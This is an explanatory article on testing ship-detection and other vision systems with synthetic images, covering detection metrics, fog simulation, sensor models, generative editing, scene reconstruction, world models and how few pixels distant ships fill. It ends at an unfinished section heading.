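# Synthetic images for testing vision systems: rare and hazardous scenes, and how far the results can be trusted

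## What is a synthetic test image, and why use one?

A synthetic test image is a picture that a computer made or substantially altered, and that engineers use to test a vision system rather than train it. Vision systems now work on ships, cars and drones, where software reports the objects in camera frames. For example, a camera lookout consists of a camera on a ship's bridge and a detector, a program that draws a box around every vessel it finds. In fog, the lookout must report a ship on a crossing course while there is still time to turn. Its developer probably has thousands of pictures of ships on clear days but hardly any of ships on a crossing course in fog.

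Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* that ships carry cameras because they are cheap for what they show. Long-wave marine radar works in bad weather but resolves small targets poorly. The automatic identification system, a radio beacon that reports a vessel's position, fails when the crew turns it off. Cameras provide detail that the other two lack, but haze, rain or darkness can obscure it.

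The foggy pictures are missing partly because there are fewer ships to photograph as fog thickens. In *Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions*, Feng, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe navigation rules that impose minor restrictions below 2,000 m of visibility, impose strict ones below 500 m and stop all movement below 50 m. Dataset builders then discard much of what remains. For *Inland Waterway Object Detection in Multi-environment*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) mounted cameras on the banks of the Yangtze to get beyond the usual clear daytime scenes, but still removed frames that heavy rain or dense fog had made unrecognisable. For *WUTDet*, a collection of 100,576 ship images mostly recorded from a supply vessel near Zhoushan, Liang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed frames with severe blur and frames without ships. Both choices make sense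 for a clean dataset, but they also remove the frames on which a lookout is most likely to fail.

### How a detector is scored

Scoring starts from the ground truth, the correct answer for each image. For a ship detector, this is a set of boxes, one around each ship, usually drawn by hand. A program compares these with the detector's boxes by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. For example, a ship's true box might be 100 pixels wide and 40 high, and the detector's box the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 80 × 40 = 3,200 pixels and together cover 4,800, so the IoU is 0.67. The detection counts as correct at the common threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75. If the ship were farther away and its box 20 pixels wide, the same 20-pixel error would leave no overlap.

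A box that matches a ship is a true positive. A box that matches no ship is a false positive, and a ship the detector misses is a false negative. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a ship, and recall is the share of ships it finds. Each box has a confidence value, and the user chooses the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off trades precision for recall, because the detector finds more ships but also produces more false positives.

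Average precision (AP) sums up this whole trade-off in one number between 0 and 1. Suppose that a small test set contains four ships and that the detector returns five boxes, here in order of confidence:

| Confidence | What the box contains | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | ship | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | ship | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | breaking wave | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
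| 0.60 | ship | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.40 | buoy | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The simplest way to calculate AP is to take the precision at each row where a new ship is found, count zero for each ship that is never found, and average over all the ships: (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. Benchmark software smooths the figures slightly first, which changes little here. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over object classes, and mAP50 is mAP with the IoU threshold set at 0.5. Liang and colleagues use a stricter version that averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. When a detector has a single fixed cut-off, testers often prefer the F1 score, which is twice the number of true positives divided by the number of boxes plus the number of ships. In the example, F1 is 6/9, or 0.67.

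These scores count every missed ship equally, whether it is a freighter 300 m ahead or a speck on the horizon. They also depend heavily on which ships are labelled in the ground truth. The evaluation images in *WUTDet* include 14,688 normal scenes, 3,380 in fog, 694 in rain and 578 in low light. Liang and colleagues write that fog degraded every detector, but in their results every detector scored higher in fog than in normal scenes, the best of them 72.9% against 71.9%. This is probably because the filtering removed the worst frames and annotators could not draw boxes around ships they could not see. The foggy images have an average of 2.9 labelled ships each, and the normal ones 4.0. A detector loses nothing by missing a ship that the fog hides completely, because that ship is not in the ground truth.

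### Training images and test images

During training, software adjusts a detector's internal weights until its output fits the labels. During a test, the weights and settings stay fixed, and the detector is the system under test. Most work on synthetic images concerns training. An early maritime example, *Leveraging synthetic imagery for collision-at-sea avoidance* (2019), rendered scenes only for training. The scenes combined five kinds of weather, including a dense fog layer, with five sea states, as seen by a human lookout and nine ship-mounted cameras. In their review, *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) still find the use of synthetic data for validation much less explored than its use for training.

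A synthetic image can be good for training a detector but unsuitable for testing it. According to several studies in that review, more variation in synthetic training images often helps a detector on real images more than greater realism does. Developers deliberately randomize light, textures and backgrounds so that the real world looks like one more variation. Unrealistic images do little harm in training, since the developer can still check the trained detector on real photographs. But as Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) write in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, a study of vision systems for drones, "Useful training data are not necessarily valid test data." Test images are used to measure how well the detector works, so they have to give accurate results.

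A test can also mislead when the same generator (the renderer or image model that makes the pictures) supplies both the training and test images. Hofmeijer and colleagues suspect that detectors can learn shortcuts from artefacts in synthetic images. A detector that has done so will score well on test images with the same artefacts, so the test will not reveal the problem.

### What a generator offers the tester

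Cost and danger are the most obvious reasons to test on artificial scenes. No responsible developer would send two ships towards each other in 300 m visibility to test an automated lookout. Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues made the same case for military systems in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition* (2024), since live exercises are expensive and recordings are often secret. As a trial, they rebuilt a road junction in Eindhoven in a game engine. They had 240 hand-labelled frames of the real junction. The engine produced 4,000 labelled frames, with vehicles placed at random along the lanes, and they judged the effort relatively small.

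The labels come with the picture, because the generator already has the position of every object. These exact labels can differ from the ones a person would make. Fokkinga and colleagues also compared real street recordings from Karlsruhe with a published virtual copy of them. In one crowded street, the real frames had 2,898 labelled vehicles and the virtual frames had 5,327, not counting very small boxes. The extra ones included cars so far behind others that a person could hardly see them. The larger of their two detectors missed 345 vehicles in the real frames and 1,681 in the virtual ones, and some of that difference comes from the labelling alone. If the generator places a ship that no camera could pick out, someone testing the fog lookout must likewise decide whether failing to detect it counts as a miss.

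The most useful thing a generator offers is control over what changes between images. Real fog at sea comes with different traffic, light and distances, so a lower score in fog may have several causes. Feng and colleagues rendered the same ships on the same tracks from the same camera positions, and changed only the haze. Visibility here means the distance at which haze has cut an object's contrast to 2%, the least that a human eye can make out. A detector trained on real images from off Singapore scored an mAP50 of 0.695 at 4,000 m visibility and 0.466 at 1,000 m. Between 800 m and 500 m the score fell from 0.424 to 0.156, and at 300 m it was 0.078. Results on the real fog images in *WUTDet* showed no sign of such a collapse. The two results come from different detectors and different versions of AP, so only their direction is comparable, but the contrast shows why a tester wants to keep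 the ships the same while the weather changes. A developer would also want to know early about the steep drop below 800 m, though it may occur at a different visibility in real haze.

Rare and hazardous are different properties, though a fog bank in a shipping lane can be both. A square-rigged sailing ship at noon is rare, but a lookout that mistakes it for a yacht does no harm. Low sun on the water is common, and it can hide a small boat dead ahead. Rarity makes real test images hard to get, and hazard determines how much their absence matters. Dataset builders can also make a condition that is common at sea rare in their data by deleting frames that look bad.

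Both properties depend on the operational design domain, meaning the stated conditions of place, weather, light and traffic in which the developer intends the system to work. Fog is routine for a ferry in a port with forty foggy mornings a year. If a lookout's stated domain excludes visibility below 1,000 m, it does not need to pass a test at 300 m, provided that something detects when visibility drops below that limit and the crew takes over.

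### The synthetic-to-real gap

These advantages matter little if the system under test behaves differently on synthetic images than on real images of the same conditions. This difference is called the synthetic-to-real gap. Hofmeijer and colleagues, like most of the literature, use the term for the drop in performance when a detector trained on synthetic images is used on real ones. When synthetic images are used for testing instead, the detector may never have processed one before, and the gap is an error in the measurement of its performance.

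A simulated image can look realistic and still give misleading test results. Fokkinga and colleagues report that the simulated junction in Eindhoven looked realistic to the human eye. The smaller detector's score fell from 0.67 by day to 0.64 at night on real frames, but from 0.55 to 0.36 on simulated ones. (Their simplified score averages the precision for each vehicle class at an IoU threshold of 0.25.) A developer with only the simulation would have concluded that darkness was a serious problem for this detector.

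The gap can also make a system look better than it is. A tester can't measure the gap once and subtract it from every result, because it varies with conditions. At the junction, it was 0.12 by day and 0.28 at night.

### Finding faults, comparing systems, estimating a failure rate

How much the gap matters depends on what the tester wants to know. It matters least when the tester is looking for faults. If the lookout misses a rendered trawler in thin fog, an engineer can investigate the suspected fault with real footage or a closer look at the training data. If the image was misleading, the engineer loses some hours of work. Success on rendered images is weak evidence that the lookout works at sea, since it may detect every rendered trawler and still miss a real one.

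When synthetic images are used to choose between two vision systems, the scores can be too low or too high, as long as the better system still scores higher. Synthetic images don't always preserve that order. Zhi and colleagues ran four vision systems on real and synthetic drone pictures of road debris. All four had F1 scores 0.076 to 0.205 lower on the synthetic set, but their ranking stayed the same. In a second case, with four other detectors and road users as the targets, all scored higher on the synthetic images, and the detector that ranked first on real images ranked last on the synthetic ones. There are too many differences between the two cases to tell why the results diverged. Zhi and colleagues therefore claim only that a synthetic benchmark that picks the right model can be trusted for that choice, not as evidence of operational safety.

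Estimating a real failure rate is the most demanding use of synthetic images. The miss rate in each condition must match reality, and so must the mix of conditions. Suppose a lookout system misses a ship in 20% of foggy encounters and 1% of clear ones. A test set that is half fog gives a miss rate of 10.5%. On a route where 2% of encounters happen in fog, the true rate is about 1.4%. A generator can produce any proportion of foggy images, so the real frequency of fog has to come from records of the route. Even when the miss rates and the mix of conditions are both right, the number of test images limits how low a failure rate the test can establish.

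Feng and colleagues propose a use of synthetic scores that needs this last degree of validity. They run dehazing software on a set of hazy images, apply the detector again, and use their earlier haze results to look up the visibility at which untreated images gave the same score. In their worked example, dehazing raises mAP50 at 800 m from 0.424 to 0.588, which converts to a visibility of 2,009 m. Because this passes the 2,000 m boundary, they present it as a justification for traffic controllers to lift restrictions. Untreated images at 2,000 m scored 0.587, so the decision to let real ships move freely in fog would depend on a difference of 0.001 between scores on game-engine images.

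## How are artificial scenes made?

Feng and colleagues made their images of ships in haze with a game engine, which renders a scene from 3D models. An engineer could also alter a real photograph, reconstruct a recorded journey and move a virtual camera through it, or generate video with a model trained on other video. These methods differ in where the ground truth comes from, how much the tester can control and which errors are typical.

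| Generator | Where the labels come from | What the tester can set | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendering from 3D models | The scene description | Every object, material, light and camera setting | Too clean, missing clutter, repeated objects |
| Altering a real image | The original labels, or a mask of the edited area | The added effect or object | Invented or shifted objects, wrong distances |
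| Reconstructing a recording | The labels of the recording | Camera path and object positions, within limits | Distortion away from the recorded path |
| Learned world model | The requested layout, or labelling afterwards | Text, layout and driving inputs | Invented objects, loss of quality in long videos |

### Rendering from 3D models

A renderer is a program that calculates an image from a description of a scene. The description includes the surfaces of every ship, wave and quay, usually as a mesh of small triangles. Each surface has a material, which sets how much light of each colour it reflects and in which directions, so that wet steel looks different from rope. The designer then adds the sun, the sky and any lamps, and places a virtual camera.

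The renderer next calculates how much light reaches each pixel. Game engines usually do this by rasterisation, which projects each triangle onto the image and estimates its brightness by approximating shadows and reflections, fast enough for live video. Path tracing is slower but closer to the physics. It follows many random paths of light from the camera back through the scene until they reach a light source, and averages the results. A single detailed frame can take ten minutes or more.

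The renderer creates labels by recording which object fills each pixel. Kamangir, Berlingeri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits of AI-Based Flower and Pod Detection*, used a plant renderer called Helios to make cowpea images for flower and pod detectors. Helios gives every flower and pod its own number and uses these numbers to produce exact outlines.

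*Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception* (Sinha, Kühn and Weinmann, 2026) describes procedural rendering, in which a designer writes the scene as a program instead of arranging it by hand. The program draws values such as ship type, heading and sun angle from set ranges and renders the result. Because the tester can change anything in the scene's description, they could produce a thousand versions of one crossing, or repeat a single version with only the sun moved.

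Rendered images contain only the variations that someone has modelled. A real harbour has rust streaks, tarpaulins, gulls, fenders and half-sunken posts, but few designers model them all, so rendered scenes tend to be too clean. If an automated lookout mistakes gulls for boats, testing it in a harbour without gulls would probably understate its false positives.

Rendered scenes are also repetitive, because good 3D models are expensive and designers reuse them. Hagn (2024) studied this in *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving with Synthetic Data*, using successive versions of two synthetic street datasets. He trained a network on each version to assign a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel, a task called segmentation, and tested it on Cityscapes, a collection of real street photographs from German cities. The score was mean intersection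 over union (mIoU), which compares the predicted and true pixels of each class as IoU compares boxes, then averages over the classes.

Dataset versions with more distinct human figures gave better recognition of real pedestrians. For the person class, a network trained on the full version of one dataset came within about 1% of one trained on Cityscapes itself. Adding more frames with the same figures did not bring a similar gain. The versions differed in other ways too, so the number of figures is probably only part of the reason. Still, a thousand rendered encounters with the same three trawlers would test a system on little more than those three vessels.

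Many ship simulators exist to train crews, which also limits their use for testing vision systems. *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (Lesy, Herremans and colleagues, 2026) compares nine simulators, including ASVSim itself, and lists only three with simulated cameras. ASVSim runs on the game engine Unreal Engine 5 and covers ports and inland waterways. Its vessels move forwards and sideways and turn, but do not heave, roll or pitch, because these motions are negligible in sheltered water. At sea, a bridge camera tilts with the waves and the horizon moves through the frame, so anyone using ASVSim to test an open-sea lookout would have to add that motion.

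### The sensor model

Even a perfect 3D scene gives only the light that reaches the camera, and a real camera changes that light considerably. Hofmeijer and colleagues list sensor characteristics among the sources of the synthetic-to-real gap, along with object appearance, background complexity and scene composition. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (Elmquist, Serban and Negrut, 2022) likewise attributes the gap to effects missing from the 3D scene or the camera model. The sensor model, the part of the simulation that imitates the camera, works through the same stages as the real device.

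Light first passes through the lens, which blurs the image slightly. The lens also bends each colour by a slightly different amount, so the red, green and blue parts of the image don't quite line up. This chromatic aberration leaves coloured fringes, mostly near the edge of the frame. The image also darkens towards the corners. *SynFog* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of simulated fog, models this darkening with the fourth power of the cosine of the viewing angle, so 56% of the light remains at 30 degrees from the centre.

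The sensor then counts the photons that reach each pixel. Photons arrive at random moments, so the count varies even when the scene doesn't change. This variation, called shot noise, is typically about the square root of the average count. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons varies by about 100, or 1%, while one that collects 100 varies by about 10, or 10%, which is why dark images look grainy. The electronics add more noise and convert the signal into a number.

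Finally, the camera's software processes the image. Each pixel on a typical sensor measures only one colour, so the software fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels. It also corrects the colour balance, adjusts the brightness curve (gamma correction) and usually compresses the file.

In 2018, Carlson, Skinner and colleagues, in *Modeling Camera Effects*, added simulated chromatic aberration (colour fringes), blur, exposure, noise and colour cast to images to improve the training of vision systems for driving. Hagn and Grau (2022), in *Optimized Data Synthesis for DNN Training and Validation by Sensor Artifact Simulation*, tried to match the camera that took the Cityscapes photographs. They measured its noise on about ten images with evenly coloured areas, and its colour fringes on ten images with traffic signs near the edge. Their model blurs the rendered image, shifts the red and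 blue channels in opposite directions, and adds random noise. It then sets the exposure so that the brightest 2% of pixels turn white, and applies gamma correction.

A segmentation network trained on synthetic street scenes scored 40.36% mIoU on Cityscapes without the sensor model and 47.63% with it. Randomly chosen sensor settings helped a little, measured settings helped more, and an automatic search that started from the measured settings gave the best result. Hagn reports 82.34% for a network trained on Cityscapes, so the sensor model closed roughly a sixth of the gap. Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from the scenes.

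That result concerns training, but Hagn and his colleagues also ran an experiment closer to a tester's situation, in which they kept the networks fixed and changed only the noise in the test images. They used three segmentation networks, each trained on a different dataset. All three got worse as the noise became strong, but two improved at first, probably because their training images contained a little noise and perfectly clean images were unfamiliar. A rendered test without noise could therefore make a vision system seem worse than it is.

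Blur seems to matter less, at least under some conditions. *SS-SFR* (2024) reports how blur affected three vision models on images from Virtual KITTI, a collection of rendered street scenes. Detection remained largely stable when average sharpness fell by about half, from 0.245 to 0.119 cycles per pixel. However, these models could learn the blur from degraded training images, and a detector trained only on sharp images might do worse. The blur was also a simple mathematical one, without the distortions of a real lens.

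In the more recent cowpea study, Kamangir and colleagues conclude that the gap between their synthetic images and real photographs came from the way the camera forms an image, not from the content of the scene. Without using labels, they tuned simulated camera effects to bring the statistics of the synthetic images closer to those of real photographs, which narrowed the gap. With the tuned images and as few as five labelled real ones, the detector matched or beat the real-data baseline at a new location, though gains were smaller for a new season.

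The difference from Hagn's results on human figures may be due to the subject. Kamangir and colleagues photographed cowpeas from 1.5 m above the ground, and the frame contained little except leaves, flowers, pods and soil. A street or harbour contains many more kinds of object, and a sensor model can't add those that the designer left out.

Image format also matters. An ordinary 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels per colour, and its exposure is set during rendering. If a sunlit hull has turned pure white, no later step can recover its detail. A high-dynamic-range (HDR) image keeps the calculated amounts of light, so a sensor model can set the exposure afterwards. Kamangir and colleagues found that HDR images improved detection more than 8-bit ones did.

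A sensor model needs settings that suit the task as well as the camera. Hagn accepts a white sky in his street images because the darker parts of the picture gain detail and the sky rarely contains anything that matters for detecting pedestrians. For a ship lookout, the same setting could erase a pale ship against a bright horizon.

Engineers can check a sensor model against the physical camera. For *TaCOS* (2024), a method of choosing robot cameras by simulation, researchers photographed a chart of grey bars and recreated it in their simulator. The simulated noise matched the real noise well at each brightness level. They then moved real and simulated cameras past the same scene and compared how well software could pick out visual features in the images. The simulation preserved the cameras' relative performance, which is enough to choose between them but not to predict how often a lookout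 will miss a ship.

### Adding objects and weather to real photographs

An altered photograph starts with a real scene, so it already contains real clutter and textures. The simplest alteration is compositing, in which an engineer cuts a ship out of one photograph and pastes it into another. The outline of the cut-out serves as the label. The ship's size, lighting and blur need to match its new position, and a hard edge around it can make it easier to detect than a ship photographed in place.

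Simulated weather changes the whole image but leaves every object in place, so the original labels still apply. The usual method for fog is a formula known as the atmospheric scattering model:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·d)

Here J is the brightness of a pixel in clear air, I is its brightness in the foggy image and A is the brightness of the fog. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that gets through, d is the distance to the object and β measures how dense the fog is. As distance grows, the light from the ship fades and light scattered by the fog replaces it. Subtracting A from both sides gives I − A = (J − A)·t, so the contrast between the ship and the fog is multiplied by t.

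Fog density follows from visibility V, the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains. Setting exp(−β·V) to 0.02 gives β = 3.912/V. At 10 km visibility, β is 0.3912 per kilometre, and a ship 5 km away has t = exp(−1.956) = 0.14. It keeps about 14% of its contrast. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a dark hull at 60 against fog at 200 would rise to about 180, so the difference drops from 140 levels to 20. At 10 km the difference would be less than 3 levels. (The formula applies to amounts of light, so software should use it before gamma correction.)

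Not everyone defines visibility in the same way. Xie and colleagues use β = 2.996/V, which corresponds to 5% remaining contrast. The two definitions produce different fog for the same stated visibility:

| Distance to the ship | Contrast left, 2% definition | Contrast left, 5% definition |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the visibility | 38% | 47% |
| Half the visibility | 14% | 22% |
| Three quarters of the visibility | 5% | 11% |
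| Equal to the visibility | 2% | 5% |

Fog that Xie and colleagues label as 300 m would have a visibility of 391 m under the 2% definition. A tester should therefore check β as well as the stated visibility before comparing results from two generators.

The formula also needs a distance for every pixel. A renderer can supply exact distances, but for a real photograph someone has to measure or estimate them. Xie and colleagues found holes and abrupt jumps in Foggy Cityscapes, a version of the street photographs with simulated fog, and attributed them to inaccurate distances. If a ship is 500 m away in 1,000 m visibility but the distance map puts it at 400 m, the simulated ship keeps 21% of its contrast instead of 14%, which makes the test easier than it should be.

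### What the fog equation leaves out

A single value of β makes the fog equally dense everywhere, but real fog is often patchy. In patchy fog, t depends on the density added up along the line of sight. A fog bank can therefore hide a ship 400 m away while a ship 800 m away in another direction remains clearly visible, which no single value of V can reproduce.

The formula also uses a single fog brightness, A, for the whole image, but at night each street lamp or headlight brightens the fog around it. Xie and colleagues point out that the formula also ignores light that reaches the fog after bouncing off the scene. To include both effects, they treated fog as a volume and traced light as it scattered inside. Their dataset has 500 street scenes, each shown with and without artificial lights, in clear air and at three fog densities.

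Other missing effects arise at the camera. Drops on the lens or the bridge window distort parts of the picture, and low sun causes glare. Noise is the most general omission. Xie and colleagues stretched the contrast of a real foggy photograph and found more noise where the fog was denser.

The hull example shows why a simulated photograph may lack this noise. Suppose the clear photograph has random noise of 3 brightness levels. The formula multiplies everything in the photograph by t, so the noise shrinks to 0.4 levels while the ship's contrast falls from 140 levels to 20. The ship stands out from the noise as well as it did in clear air. In real fog, the camera adds its noise after the light has passed through the fog. If that noise is still about 3 levels, the ship's contrast relative to the noise is about one-seventh of what it is in the simulated picture.

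The remedy is to apply the sensor model after adding the fog. Xie and colleagues do this with sensor settings calibrated on a phone camera. They report that detection models trained on their images were more accurate in real fog than the comparison models. This result is again about training, and it reflects the more realistic light as well as the sensor model, so it doesn't show how much the noise alone contributes.

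To check the simulated fog, Xie and colleagues filled a glass tank with mist, measured its density with a laser and photographed a colour chart inside. They rendered a virtual copy of the tank at the same density. This compares real and simulated fog directly, but the tank was only 1.5 m long, so the test can't show whether the simulation is accurate for uneven fog over several hundred metres of water.

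### Changing images with learned models

A neural network can learn effects from examples when they are hard to put into a formula. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks together, one that produces images and one that rates how likely each image is to be real. Training pushes the first network towards images that get higher ratings. In translation between domains, the first network changes the style of an existing picture, for example from rendered to photographic or from sunny to foggy. It can learn this from two unmatched collections of images, so nobody has to photograph the same ship in both conditions.

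The network may also change the content of an image. The Cityscapes photographs show the Mercedes star on the bonnet of the car that recorded them, and according to Hagn, translation networks often add this star to synthetic images when imitating Cityscapes. This is understandable, since the star makes an image look more like the real ones. But the label file still describes the original image, so if a network added a small boat to the horizon and a lookout detected it, the detection would count as a false positive.

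Hagn considers such images unsuitable for validation because engineers can't trace an error to its cause. Kamangir and colleagues warn that translation can shift content near the edges of objects, so the bounding boxes no longer fit. Testers also can't adjust the lens or exposure separately, because the network has learned the look of the photographs as a whole.

A GAN can do less damage if it is used for only part of the image. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a dataset for training and testing traffic sign recognition, combines GAN-made textures for dirt and wear with analytical modelling. As long as the GAN changes only a sign's surface, the sign's position and meaning remain known.

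Diffusion models, a newer type of image generator, are trained to remove noise from pictures. To create a picture, the model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, usually guided by a text description. In a form of editing called inpainting, the model replaces only a chosen area of a real photograph, such as a patch of water where the tester wants a ship.

SynSur, a system described by Sinha and colleagues, adds scratches and pits to pictures of intact industrial surfaces. Engineers adapt a text-to-image model to a small set of real defects, use it to paint new defects inside a mask, discard the poor results and generate labels automatically. SynSur made 420 labelled images in about eight hours of computing on graphics processors. Without the adaptation step, the defects looked plausible but did not match the real ones. The unfiltered images also contained far too many very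 small defects.

Labels were the largest problem. The mask marks where a defect may appear, but the painted defect might fill only part of it, so a second model has to find the defect's outline. This worked for pits but failed for thin, faint scratches, so the developers had to use the whole mask as the label. The outline of a grey hull in haze would probably be just as hard to find, because the hull is also faint. Diffusion editing can also remove a ship only a few pixels wide, which matters most in views of the horizon.

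Sinha and colleagues compare a formula with a generative model for simulating damage to autochromes, early colour photographs in which the green dye can spread. The generative model produced more convincing damage, but its exact extent was much harder to control. Because the damaged area was also the label, they prefer the formula for this task. More generally, they recommend using a conventional model to set the ground truth and a generative one to adjust the appearance.

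### Reconstructing a recorded journey

Reconstruction turns a recording into a 3D scene. Software first works out where the camera was for each frame, then adjusts the 3D scene until images rendered from those positions match the recorded ones. A tester can afterwards move the camera, or move a recorded car closer to it, and render what the camera would have recorded.

A neural radiance field (NeRF) stores the scene in a neural network, which gives a colour and a density for any point in space and viewing direction. To calculate a pixel, the software takes many points along the line of sight and adds up their colours. Points behind dense material count for less because their light fades exponentially, as in the fog equation. Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a very large number of soft, coloured blobs, each with its own position, shape and opacity. Graphics processors can draw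 these much faster than they can render a NeRF.

Both methods can match every recorded frame and still get the scene wrong. Suppose a line of sight passes through a half-transparent blob of brightness 100 and ends at a wall of brightness 200. The pixel's brightness is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 150, the same as for a wall of brightness 150 with nothing in front of it. Images from other viewpoints could distinguish the two scenes, but a car driving down a straight road records the street from a narrow range of positions. If the tester moves the camera one lane to the side, the blob may appear as a smear in mid-air. Surfaces that no camera recorded, such as the far side of a parked van, will be blank or wrong.

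The robotaxi company Waymo reports such visual breakdowns in Gaussian splatting when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one (*The Waymo World Model*, 2026). The company mentions this to promote its own alternative, and doesn't say how far apart the routes must be before the problem begins.

The labels come from the recording. If annotators have drawn a 3D box around a car, the box can move with the car, but so does any error in the original box. Lighting is harder to change because shadows and reflections are part of the recorded colours. A car moved out of the shade may stay dark and leave its old shadow behind. Moving water is especially hard to reconstruct because the waves change between frames, leaving no fixed surface.

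Reconstruction is therefore most useful for small changes to real events. A tester could take a recorded near miss and move the other vehicle two metres closer. The method is less suitable for a hazard that nobody has recorded.

### Generating video with world models

A world model is a neural network that generates video in response to inputs such as steering, without needing a designer to build a 3D scene. Google DeepMind previewed Genie 3 in August 2025. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose world model for interactive environments. Waymo adapted Genie 3 for driving and announced the result on 6 February 2026 (Bloomberg, *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout*, 2026).

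According to Waymo, most driving simulators learn only from their developers' own road recordings. The Genie 3 model had already learned from a large and varied collection of videos, so Waymo can use it to generate scenes that its cars have never recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant on the road and a flooded street with floating furniture. Further training taught the model to produce lidar data, the distances that Waymo's cars measure with lasers, alongside the camera images.

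Engineers can control the model in three ways. They can enter driving actions, for example to check whether the car could have safely gone ahead when it actually gave way. They can set the layout of the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. They can also describe the time of day, the weather or a whole scene in words.

When a video is generated from a requested layout, the layout can supply the labels, provided that the video follows it. When a scene comes from text alone, a person or another model has to label the video afterwards. Waymo can convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with lidar, and claims that this method gives the most realistic results because it starts from real footage. But a dashcam doesn't measure distance, so the model has to infer the lidar data, which means they can't serve as independent evidence of where the objects were.

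Waymo acknowledges that quality is harder to keep stable in longer simulations, but says a more efficient version of the model can produce longer scenes that are still highly realistic. The announcement supports this with demonstration videos and gives no error rates. The rarest scenes would be difficult to check directly anyway, because there may be no real recording of a similar event to compare them with.

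Waymo presents the model both as a way to prepare its driving system for rare events and as a more rigorous safety benchmark. Using it for both would again create the problem of artefacts shared by training and test images. Separate generators would reduce this risk.

Control through words is also imprecise. Waymo's weather examples include "Foggy", but the developer of a lookout system needs to know the visibility in metres. In Feng and colleagues' rendered haze, the detector did far worse when visibility was 300 m than when it was 800 m, though both could be called "foggy". To use a generated video for this kind of test, the developer would first have to estimate its visibility, for instance from the contrast of objects at known distances.

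## What happens when the scene is a ship on the horizon?

A camera lookout gives more warning the farther away it detects a ship. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each close a 15 km gap in about 16 minutes. But at 15 km even a large ship fills only a few pixels of an ordinary video frame, and many methods for making synthetic scenes handle such small objects badly.

### How many pixels a distant ship fills

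The curvature of the Earth limits how far a camera can see across water. For a camera at height h, the distance to the horizon is approximately

d = √(2·R·h)

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. A camera 25 m above the water therefore has its horizon at √(2 × 6,371,000 × 25) = 17,800 m, or 17.8 km. (The atmosphere bends light slightly downwards, which usually extends this to a little over 19 km. The figures below ignore this.) A ship beyond the horizon disappears from the bottom up. At a distance D, the sea hides the lowest (D − d)²/(2R) of the ship, which comes to about 12 m at 30 km. In a simulation with a flat sea, by contrast, the whole hull stays visible at any distance.

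Suppose the camera has 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view. Its focal length is 960/tan 30° = 1,663 pixels, so an object of size s at distance D covers about 1,663 × s/D pixels. A ship 200 m long and 30 m high, seen side-on at 15 km, covers 22 pixels by 3. Each pixel spans 9 m of the ship, so the bridge, funnel and cranes merge into a few grey pixels.

A pixel near the centre of the example camera's image is about 2 arcminutes wide, or a thirtieth of a degree. According to Maritime Reporter (2021), the minimum eyesight requirement for deck officers corresponds to the same resolution. The camera's image is therefore roughly as sharp as the view of an officer who only just meets that requirement and isn't using binoculars.

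A narrower view or more pixels would help. Jokela and Kauvo (2023), in *Electronic Lookout Technical Requirements*, ask for at least 70 pixels per horizontal degree, while the example camera has about 30. A camera whose image is 1,920 pixels wide meets that requirement only if its view is no wider than 27 degrees. They also want the lookout to cover 120 degrees ahead of the ship, which would take five such cameras side by side.

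| Distance to the ship | Part hidden by the sea | Visible part, example camera (pixels) | Visible part, 70 pixels per degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | none | 67 × 10 | 160 × 24 |
| 10 km | none | 33 × 5 | 80 × 12 |
| 15 km | none | 22 × 3 | 53 × 8 |
| 20 km | 0.4 m | 17 × 2 | 40 × 6 |
| 30 km | 12 m | 11 × 1 | 27 × 2 |

Small craft are harder to detect. Jokela and Kauvo want the lookout to detect a boat 10 m long and 2 m high at 6.3 km, where it would be about 6 pixels long and 1 pixel high even at a resolution of 70 pixels per degree.

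Jokela and Kauvo based part of their list on field tests. In February and March 2023, they pointed three zoom cameras out to sea from the Harmaja pilot station off Helsinki and ran a detector trained on ships. It found the ferry MyStar at about 19 km, with a confidence of 0.38 and a bounding box as small as 7 × 11 pixels, and the ferry Viking XPRS at 20 km, with a confidence of 0.67 and a box of 7 × 12 pixels. They conclude that existing cameras and detectors can meet their 20.4 km range requirement for large ships.

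The evidence for this is weak. Both detections were at slightly less than the required range, and the detector tests used only clear-weather images. The detector is also required to find each object 80% of the time, and two successes don't show how often it finds a ship at that distance.

Small errors in box position also have a large effect on the score at this size. Suppose the true box around the ship at 15 km is 22 pixels wide and 3 high, and the detector's box is the same size but one pixel too high. The boxes share two rows out of four, so the IoU is 0.5, just enough to count as correct at the usual threshold. An error of two pixels lowers the IoU to 0.2, and the detection then counts as both a missed ship and a false positive. A generator that shifts the ship's outline by a pixel or two can therefore cause a good detection to be scored as wrong.

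### Why a diffusion model can lose the ship

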